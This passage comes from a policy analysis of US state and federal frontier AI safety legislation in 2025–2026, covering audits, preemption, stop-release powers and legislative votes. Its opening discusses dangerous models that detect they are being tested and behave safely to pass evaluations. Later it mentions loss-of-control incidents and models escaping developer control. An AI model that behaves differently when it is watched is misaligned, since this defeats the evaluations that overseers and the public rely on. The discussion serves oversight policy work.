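That could still be worthwhile. If each false alarm delays a release by a month, the test causes 19 months of delay, spread over many products, and stops eight models that might each have killed hundreds of people. But suppose that half of the dangerous models the test would have caught now detect that they are being tested and behave safely. The test then stops only four dangerous models and still delays 19 safe ones, and nobody can tell from the results that it has become worse.

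Apollo concludes that evaluators need deeper access to a model, including to its written reasoning, which may show signs that it suspects a test. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such access, but its argument is sound. A legislature could require this access before it attaches serious consequences to test results, since evaluators need the access to improve their tests.

### A finding needs someone who can act on it

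The arrangements so far separate the test from the power to stop a release in different ways.

| Arrangement | Must an outsider test the model? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York, current law | No; the developer discloses whether outsiders took part | The developer |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | No | The developer, with the state able to sue |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The developer; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
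| US and UK government institutes | No; companies volunteer | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators | No; companies volunteer | The developer |

An annual compliance audit works even if the auditor has no power to block anything, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty under existing law months after the auditor reports a breach. An evaluation before release loses much of its value if action takes that long. If an evaluator finds two days before launch that a model can help make a pathogen, somebody has to be able to stop the launch. Without a law, only the developer can do that, and it has the most to lose from a delay.

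A legislature might require only the test and leave the release decision to the company. But the company couldn't launch until the evaluator finished, so a slow or stubborn evaluator could delay a model without any legal authority to forbid it. People who oppose licensing therefore have reason to oppose the testing duty as well. The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that several bills in Congress would require evaluations before release, but that none has become law.

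A time limit would further separate the evaluation from the decision to release the model. The law could give an evaluator 30 days with a model, require the company to publish whatever the evaluator had written by then, and allow the release to go ahead. Customers, journalists and the Attorney General would have the evidence on the day of the launch. But a company determined to release a dangerous model could still do so after the 30 days.

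## Proposals that join the parts again, June to December 2026

Even with a deadline for evaluators, the company would still decide whether to release its model. Between June and November 2026, several proposals for federal law would have given the government a say in that decision. They also combined audits, transparency reports and sometimes whistleblower protection in a single bill, as California's SB 1047 had. In return, most would have preempted some state law, and preemption became the main point of conflict.

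### Preemption before the packages

Supporters of preemption had already tried to get it on its own. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework.

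In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, sought comment on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the order itself, because an instruction to government lawyers doesn't displace a state law. But the threat of a lawsuit can influence legislators before any court rules. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on notices, though legislators may have had other reasons for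 the change. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The administration also sought promises from the companies. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so it does not displace state law or give the government new power over a release. The companies' promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator is much looser than the Illinois audit duty.

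Companies that wanted one national rule therefore still needed Congress, and the 2025 vote suggested that Congress wouldn't grant preemption without something in return.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed such an exchange on 4 June 2026. With two more members from each party, they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Much of the draft dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research, but its chapter on frontier models included audits, whistleblower protection and transparency reports.

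The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes transparency duties close to California's. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model, and companies would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

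The audits went much further than those in Illinois. A large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. IAPP's *A view from DC* says these audits would happen twice a year. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget.

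The whistleblower section protected employees and independent contractors who reported a violation of federal AI law. It covered AI companies generally, and workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. Combining this protection with the transparency duties made it more useful, because the draft itself created much of the federal law that workers might report a company for breaking.

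The sponsors' summary lists no power to stop a release. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a forum post about the draft, calls it a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill.

In exchange, states would have lost, for three years, the power to enforce laws that specifically regulated AI model development. General laws, common-law claims and rules on how people use AI would have survived. But the preemption covered the development of any AI model, while the new federal safety duties applied mainly to frontier developers. Trahan's office confirmed, for example, that California would lose a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call points out that the draft didn't distinguish this from preempting them.

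Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption clause a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawmakers expected technology companies to use the clause to challenge other state measures in court. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

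### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the bill as part of the Great American AI Act framework, and the sponsors' summaries support this. The new bill kept the earlier package's chapter on frontier models and left out the parts on jobs, cybersecurity and research.

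They also dropped the whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post comparing the two texts, calls that section the best-designed part of the June draft. A separate whistleblower bill was still before Congress, but Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill might not protect contracted evaluators or employees who report breaches of state AI law.

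The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "large frontier developer" differently from the states. A company qualifies if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A start-up with little revenue but a lot of investors' money could therefore have to write a federal framework but avoid California's heaviest duties. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

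Large developers would have to publish a framework and follow it, much as they do in California. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the framework, so a company could no longer comply just by promising "appropriate testing". All frontier developers would publish transparency reports.

They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill's definition of an incident includes "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this definition, though it didn't have to under California's.

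The bill is weaker than SB 53 on false statements to the public. It prohibits them only in transparency reports, and only if the company makes them knowingly. SB 53 covers materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The bill also penalises false information in a large developer's registration with the government, and material misrepresentations in certain reports that very large developers must send to the Under Secretary.

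The June draft's audit became two duties. Every large developer would need an annual compliance audit, in wording that closely follows the Illinois law. The auditor would have access to the company's personnel, systems and documents, and the Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy of the report. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their framework and safeguards were adequate. The verifier's review addresses the main weakness of a compliance audit, which is that a company can pass by following a poor framework.

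The standard for adequacy is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion of benefits and estimates a 1 percent chance that it will contribute to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes on a simple comparison. Many people would find that risk unacceptable, especially if they would bear the harm while the company's customers got most of the benefits. The bill leaves the method of assessment largely to the Under Secretary's rules and the verifiers' own plans.

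A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without warning the company first. The company would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary issued a final one, which could last another 90 days and be renewed on new findings. Until the provisional order lapsed or was replaced by a final one, courts could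 review it only on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

This power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a material risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away.

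Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. This is narrower than the preemption in the June draft, but it has no end date. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), says that the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

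State whistleblower laws are not on the list. Californian employees would probably keep their protection when reporting a catastrophic danger, but the protection for reporting a breach of SB 53's transparency duties would have little effect if those duties no longer applied. Employees could still rely on the state's general whistleblower law when reporting a breach of the federal act.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

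Less is known about a bill that the Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in the Senate in September. Reuters got its terms from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Two aides told Reuters that the bill would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. SB 1047 had a duty of reasonable care, and the later state laws left it out. The draft would also let the government block the release of certain models, subject to a challenge in federal court, and override state AI laws. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government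 experts to verify and test their models. The text has not been published, so nobody outside the talks can tell how the draft treats whistleblowers or company reports.

On 16 October, Politico cited three people with knowledge of the effort in reporting that Anthropic had quietly shown lawmakers its own draft bill. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft reflected a framework Anthropic had published in June and confirmed that the bill would require testing, transparency and independent evaluation, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Press reports and lawyers' summaries are the sources for the more detailed terms.

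Anthropic's draft bill joins all three parts. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that developers would have to publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

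The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The judge could do so only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model before defending the decision. Anthropic's proposal would require the department to persuade a judge first, which would protect companies from mistaken or politically motivated orders. But if the evaluator is right that a model is dangerous, people could be using it while the court considers the evidence.

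Both proposals would prevent other federal officials from halting a model on these grounds. Anthropic has an unusual reason to want that limit, because in June the administration forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three areas as in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Bullock's comparison gives some reason to doubt that its draft is strong enough to justify overriding the states.

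### Two proposals for a federal floor

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. (Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal with the same name.) *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The announcement doesn't mention whistleblowers. States could adopt stronger protections.

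Trahan also released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that day. It included "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it was more protective than the federal one. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the rewrite would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Politico also reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

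A floor may be hard to apply. California gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, while the original FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. California's deadline is therefore less protective, but its ban on false statements is more protective because it covers more statements. A court that compared each state law as a whole would have to decide which difference mattered more, while a court that compared the laws one provision at a time could leave a company following some rules from each.

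| Proposal | Audits or outside review | Whistleblower protection | Safety plans and public reports | Who could stop a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Licensed verifiers, twice a year | Yes | Yes | No such power in the sponsors' summary | Blocks laws on AI model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Annual audit; licensed verifier for very large developers | No | Yes | Secretary of Commerce | Blocks state duties in three areas, with no end date |
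| Senate draft, reported in September | Under negotiation | Not known | Not known | The government, subject to court challenge | Overrides state AI laws; extent not known |
| Anthropic's draft, reported in October | Registered evaluators | Yes | Yes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides some laws in the same three areas |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Outside review; details to come | Not in the announcement | Yes | The government, in an emergency | Lets states go further |
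| Trahan's rewrite, November | Reported to add audits of self-improvement | Not known | Reported to add disclosures on self-improvement | Not known | Replaces only weaker state laws |

### The case for one national rule

The best argument for preemption is that it could win support for stronger safety rules than any state has enacted. No state licenses verifiers to judge whether a framework is adequate, and none can order a company to stop using a model. Congress could provide for both nationwide. A party that cares most about uniform rules might accept these measures in exchange, as the groups in the earlier logrolling example accepted parts they disliked.

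National rules also suit the problem, because a model released from California is available in Illinois the same day, and the federal government knows more than any state about biological weapons and foreign hackers. Obernolte said that the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", in a statement quoted by Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

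Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a conference on 1 December that he wanted a consistent standard, not preemption "for its own sake" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He warned that states might define AI products differently, and that the cost of complying with inconsistent rules would fall hardest on small businesses.

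The cost argument for preemption is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue on the assumption that AI would spread faster. These figures cover AI laws of many kinds, whereas the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical and exempt small businesses from their heaviest duties.

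Some companies have not accepted the exchange either. In July, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the FRONTIER Act, and CCIA was not among them.

### The case for keeping state laws

States have acted while Congress has not, and they can correct their mistakes faster. California could add near misses to its definition of a critical safety incident in its next session. It could not do so under the original FRONTIER Act, even if the federal definition had a similar gap. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill died after the White House opposed it, told the December conference that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He attributed the three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, but it was in the June draft. His objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act because its preemption is permanent.

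Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can reply that the Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year, and could update them when necessary. That is a good answer about the contents of frameworks, but it doesn't address which companies the bill covers. The Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. If a small, cheap model became dangerous, as Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047, the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds to include it, and states could not regulate it themselves in those three areas.

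Preemption would also free some companies from state duties without subjecting them to the matching federal ones. For example, Illinois would require an audit of a frontier developer with annual revenue of $700 million that has spent $900 million on AI in three years. The developer would fall below the federal spending threshold for an audit, but the preemption clause would still stop Illinois from enforcing its requirement. Such companies may be rare, but a more careful clause would displace a state duty only where a federal one replaced it.

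A related risk, according to the forum post that compares the two texts, is that a court might strike down the federal transparency duties as compelled speech but leave the preemption clause in force. Nobody would then have a duty to publish anything about catastrophic risk, and the states could not restore one. The post suggests a one-sentence fix under which preemption would apply only while the federal duties remain in force.

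Enforcement is another worry for states. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue a company. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop while the federal one continued. A state that distrusted the administration might fear that it would bring a weak case or settle early.

The bill would leave generally applicable laws in force, so California could probably continue its public nuisance and unfair competition lawsuit over OpenAI's cyber incidents.

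Alan Butler, EPIC's director, thinks Congress should identify the strongest protections in state law and match them. If a state rule then directly conflicted with a federal one, federal law would prevail, as it ordinarily does. Companies would still face the risk of one large state setting the rule for everyone, since a developer can't easily build a separate model for California. Voters elsewhere would have no say in that rule. This is the strongest objection to a federal minimum that states can exceed, but the federal alternative for now is to have no rule.

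The dispute does not strictly follow party lines. Three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which includes a preemption clause, while Maloy, a Republican, wants to let Utah set its own safeguards. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, even though his own bill dealt with frontier models.

### California's next proposals

On 18 November, California published recommendations for more AI safety legislation. They include safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Law360 (Varona, 2026). The state presented them as a response to a "gap" in federal oversight. The Legislature would still have to turn them into law.

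The June draft would have blocked most rules of this kind for three years, because they regulate how companies develop models. The FRONTIER Act might allow them, because a minimum safety standard or a state power to stop a model isn't clearly a rule on disclosure, audits or incident reports. A company could still argue that such rules conflict with the federal scheme. Under the Act, California might lose the duties that were easiest to pass in 2025 but remain free to enact a duty of care, the kind of provision that helped defeat SB 1047.

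### After the midterm elections

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees in July and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will expire in early January unless Congress passes it. At the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text of her rewrite. The SAFE AI Act existed only as an outline, and its sponsors were asking experts for advice on the wording.

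The Senate and Anthropic drafts remained private. Cruz and Thune, who led the Senate talks, will lose their majority in January, so a new version would need support from Democratic leaders. Anthropic needs a member of Congress to introduce its text as a bill.

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. One new member is Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. He wants a federal law with transparency duties, independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protection, which is close to the package in SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed.

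The Democratic majority in the House could pass a bill with a federal floor, which would leave stronger state rules in place, without any Republican votes, so Trahan would not need Obernolte's support there. In the Senate, Democrats would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming every member voted.

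## Whether splitting the bill built consensus

If the argument for splitting SB 1047 was right, later bills that kept its less disputed parts should have won over opponents of the original, whether legislators, governors or the companies that would have to comply.

### The votes

| Bill | Senate | Lower house | Senate vote on the lower house's changes | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | 32–1 | 48–16 | 30–9 | Vetoed, 29 September 2024 |
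| SB 53, California | 37–0 | 59–7 | 29–8 | Signed, 29 September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | 58–1 | 119–22 | None | Signed on condition of amendments, 19 December 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois | 52–5 | 110–0 | None | Signed, 6 July 2026 |

The California State Assembly's journal confirms the 48 to 16 vote on SB 1047. LegiScan's copies of the legislative histories confirm the SB 53 and Illinois votes. The New York figures are the counts reported at the time.

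Early counts of the Assembly vote on SB 53 understate its support. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis written for the Senate's final vote, gives 45 to 7 and notes that the roll call was not yet available. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* has the same figure. The final count was 59 ayes, probably because Assembly members can add votes after the roll call. The narrower bill therefore received 11 more votes than SB 1047, which had 48, although the early count would put it three behind.

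Support among Assembly members who voted rose from 75 percent for SB 1047 to 89 percent in 2025, which is the best evidence in the voting record that splitting the bill built consensus. Seven of the 16 votes against SB 1047 came from Democrats, so the majority party had opponents to win over. But an election came between the two votes. At least four of the 16 opponents had left the Assembly by 2025, so some of the change came from new members rather than from members changing their minds.

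Senate support hardly changed between the two bills. The final votes were 30 to 9 on SB 1047, or 77 percent of those voting, and 29 to 8 on SB 53, or 78 percent.

The Senate passed SB 53 unanimously in May 2025, before the bill required transparency reports, so that vote doesn't show support for them. In early July, FastDemocracy still listed the bill under the title "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". All ten Republican senators voted for the May version. Eight senators voted against the final version, and at least five of them must have voted for the bill in May, since only three senators missed that vote.

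The whistleblower bill passed without opposition on its own and gained eight opponents when it grew, which supporters of splitting could say they predicted. But SB 1047 also gained eight opponents between its first and last Senate votes, even though it had become narrower. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) notes that Wiener removed the planned Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury two weeks before the final votes. The likelier cause of the added opposition to both bills is that opponents pay more attention to a bill that is about to reach the governor.

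Committee votes also don't suggest that audits reduced support. The Assembly's privacy committee approved SB 1047 by 8 to 0 in June 2024, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. It approved SB 53 by 10 to 0 in July 2025, when it added the audit clause, and by 12 to 1 in September, after the clause was removed. These numbers are small, and members may have voted to let a bill advance.

Legislators in New York and Illinois were also willing to pass the disputed parts, so splitting those parts off could have gained few votes. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by wide margins when it still banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. No member of the Illinois House voted against SB 315, the only one of the three enacted laws that requires audits.

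### Governors and companies

The clearest change was in the position of California's governor, Newsom, who vetoed the larger bill and signed the smaller one exactly a year later. This is about as close to an experiment as this history offers, because the governor, the bills' author and the computing threshold stayed the same. But it is only one comparison, and the bills differed in more than size.

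Newsom's complaint about SB 1047's "stringent standards" explains the change better than his complaint about which models it covered. SB 53 has no duty of care and no ban on risky releases. He had also objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost and could miss smaller, dangerous ones. But SB 53 kept the computing threshold and limited its heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it did less about small models than the bill he vetoed.

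New York's governor, Hochul, was also more cautious than its legislature, and made removing the ban on unreasonably risky releases a condition of signing. Both governors therefore accepted disclosure without controls on conduct. Illinois governor JB Pritzker accepted audits too, and presented the law as making his state a "national leader in setting guardrails", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

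Companies moved as well. In the table, a dash means that the group's position is not known.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought changes; welcomed the signed law | Supported the signed law | Supported |
| Anthropic | Said benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Endorsed | Supported the signed law | Supported |
| Google | Raised concerns | – | – | – |
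| Meta | Warned against it | Called the signed law a positive step | – | – |
| Trade groups | U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed | Two opposed; three opposed unless amended | – | Industry lobbyists sought a common standard |
| Safety groups | Sponsored | Sponsored | Supported | Advocates called it a first step |

Anthropic's change of position is the easiest to connect to splitting the bill. In 2024 it had objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred and to a vague duty of care. SB 53 left out the duty of care and limited enforcement mostly to what companies disclose and promise. But Anthropic had also warned that year against a law that required only disclosure, so getting what it had asked for doesn't fully explain its endorsement.

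OpenAI's change is harder to explain this way. Its 2024 letter argued that the federal government should handle these risks. That objection applies to any state law, large or small, so removing liability could not have answered it. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they followed a federal or European equivalent. By 2026 it was supporting an Illinois bill that required annual audits. OpenAI had become more willing to accept state regulation in general.

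Companies also lose little by publicly supporting a law that has been signed or that they expect to pass, and they may gain some influence over how the state applies it. In 2025 a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz chose Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target. Brockman gave the money personally, so his donation isn't evidence of OpenAI's own position, but the fund's choice suggests that some people who run or fund the AI companies did not share their policy teams' agreement.

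Trade groups remained the most resistant. Five of them still opposed SB 53 or wanted changes after the late concessions.

### Taking parts out and passing parts alone

None of these laws tests the idea of passing each component separately. When SB 53 reached Newsom, Wiener said it required transparency, protected whistleblowers and created a public computing cluster (quoted in Ha, 2025, *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*). Illinois combined transparency duties, audits and whistleblower protection in one act. These laws are packages with the most disputed parts taken out. Their success shows that a smaller package can pass, but not that each part could have passed alone or attracted the same support in separate votes.

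Illinois legislators advanced SB 315 alongside seven other AI bills, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Illinois therefore split AI policy by subject but kept the parts about frontier models together. This division is sensible if some parts need each other to work, as an audit and the framework it checks do.

A few cases come closer to separate enactment:

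- Connecticut legislated on AI whistleblowers in 2026 without adopting the frontier template that the other three states share.
- The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no audit or transparency duties. It had sponsors from both parties but still hadn't passed 18 months after its introduction.
- California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, separately from its frontier law. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

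Splitting the bill has a mixed record. Connecticut's legislature protected AI whistleblowers without passing a frontier package. The federal bill failed despite having sponsors from both parties, but Congress passes few standalone bills of any kind, so the failure is weak evidence about AI legislation in particular.

California's auditor laws are the hardest for supporters of splitting to explain. The state passed separate laws on auditors, but only after leaving out the requirement that developers hire one. Illinois passed an audit requirement as part of a package. One comparison can't prove that the package was the reason, since Illinois also had a different governor and acted before California's two laws passed. But if combining the parts were the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite result.

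### What else had changed

Several things happened between the veto and the later laws that might have produced agreement even if nobody had thought of splitting the bill.

Newsom's expert group is the explanation for SB 53 that best fits the timing. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open to Future CA Regulation* (2024) reports that when he vetoed SB 1047, he promised to work with legislators and experts on rules with a firmer empirical basis. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. Wiener amended SB 53 three weeks later, on 8 July, and his office said that the new version drew on the group's recommendations. That would have made the bill awkward for Newsom to veto, because he had requested the group's advice.

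Supporters of splitting can answer that the report was part of their case, since it recommended policies that generate evidence. They are partly right, but the group also called for independent verification, and the Assembly removed the audit clause anyway. The report is a better explanation for Newsom's trust in the bill's approach than for which parts survived. It also can't explain the New York legislature's vote, which came five days before the final report, though legislators there could have read the March draft.

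The higher revenue threshold is a weaker explanation. Legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million about a week before the final votes, which might have reassured smaller companies and their investors. The change didn't help OpenAI, Google or Meta, whose revenue was far above either figure, and it made Newsom's objection about small models more pressing. There is also no sign that legislators were waiting for the increase, since the Assembly committee had approved the lower threshold without dissent.

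For New York and Illinois, the strongest explanation is that developers wanted state rules to match. This could hardly have helped the first law, California's SB 53, because there was no earlier state law to match. Once SB 53 existed, a similar law in another state added little cost for developers, while a different one might add a lot. Hochul's amendments in New York copied much of California's text. CNHI reported that Illinois lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists, and Capitol News Illinois reported that they had modelled their bill on the California and New York laws.

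The audit duty is a problem for this explanation, because no other state had one. Companies may have accepted it because an annual audit is a small burden compared with conflicting state definitions. They may also have liked a provision, noted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that reserves AI regulation to the state and so stops Illinois cities and counties from writing their own rules. If companies tolerated the audit to get uniform rules within the state, that is a trade a package makes possible, but there is no public evidence that anyone negotiated it in those terms.

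The threat of federal preemption could have either helped or hindered consensus. The US Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws a week before Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53. After that vote, companies could no longer assume that Congress would make state bills irrelevant, so they had more reason to shape them. This fits OpenAI's change of approach better than the removal of liability does.

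New York's case is harder to interpret. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The order might have encouraged her to weaken the act or to sign before federal pressure grew, but it came six months after the legislature voted. CNHI reported that by May 2026 Trump was considering a further order on what developers should report. That may have made disclosure seem less objectionable to Republicans in Illinois.

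Growing public concern is easy to overrate as a cause. The public learned of the best-known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, after Pritzker had signed the Illinois law, so it can't account for any of the three state laws. It probably did affect later events, including OpenAI's request to widen SB 53 and California's recommendations in November. Less dramatic worries may have helped earlier, but legislators had already passed SB 1047 by wide margins in 2024, when public concern was presumably lower.

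In California, it isn't possible to separate the effect of the smaller bill from that of the expert report, since Newsom got both at once. In the later states, matching rules and the failure of the moratorium explain more of the consensus than splitting the bill does. But if splitting the bill got SB 53 signed, it still helped indirectly by giving New York and Illinois a law to copy.

### Utah

Utah is a useful test because its bill had already been narrowed in the way that worked in California. House Bill 286, introduced by Republican Doug Fiefia, covered safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in February 2026.

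The White House's opposition is the best available explanation for the bill's failure, since a Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent. But Utah's senators may also have had their own doubts, and one committee vote is weak evidence of what the whole legislature wanted.

An opponent who objects to one section will accept a bill without it, but the White House called the Utah bill "unfixable." It wanted one light national standard, so it had reason to object to any state law of this kind. OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had made the same complaint about SB 1047, and the Utah case shows that removing the disputed parts doesn't answer it.

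Three months later, Illinois Republicans supported a stronger bill. LegiScan lists 11 Republicans among its sponsors, including the party's leaders in both chambers, Tony McCombie and John Curran. Both became sponsors on the day of the House vote, after the Senate had passed the bill.

The difference may be partly because Republicans control Utah's legislature, so a Republican White House could stop the bill there by persuading its own party. Democrats hold large majorities in Illinois and didn't need Republican votes, so Republicans there gained little by opposing a bill that OpenAI and Anthropic supported. The unanimous House vote may therefore overstate how many Republicans would have backed the bill if they could have blocked it.

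The Illinois vote was also quick. Legislators used a placeholder bill filed in January 2025, and its sponsor filed the first substantive amendment on 11 May 2026. The House passed the finished bill 16 days later. Speed can indicate agreement, but it leaves opponents less time to organise.

Utah and Illinois together suggest that members of both parties can agree on disclosure and employee protection. A dispute between the state and federal governments, with Republicans on both sides, stopped the Utah bill.

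### Whether the missing parts came back

Supporters of splitting the bill expected a legislature to start with the easier parts and return for the rest. Critics feared that passing the easier parts would remove the pressure to pass the harder ones. By December 2026, some but not all of the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 left out had returned.

| Part of SB 1047 missing from SB 53 | In force or enacted in a state frontier law | In a federal proposal |
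|---|---|---|
| Annual compliance audit | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
| 72-hour deadline for incident reports | New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
| Reports of loss of control when nobody is hurt | No | FRONTIER Act |
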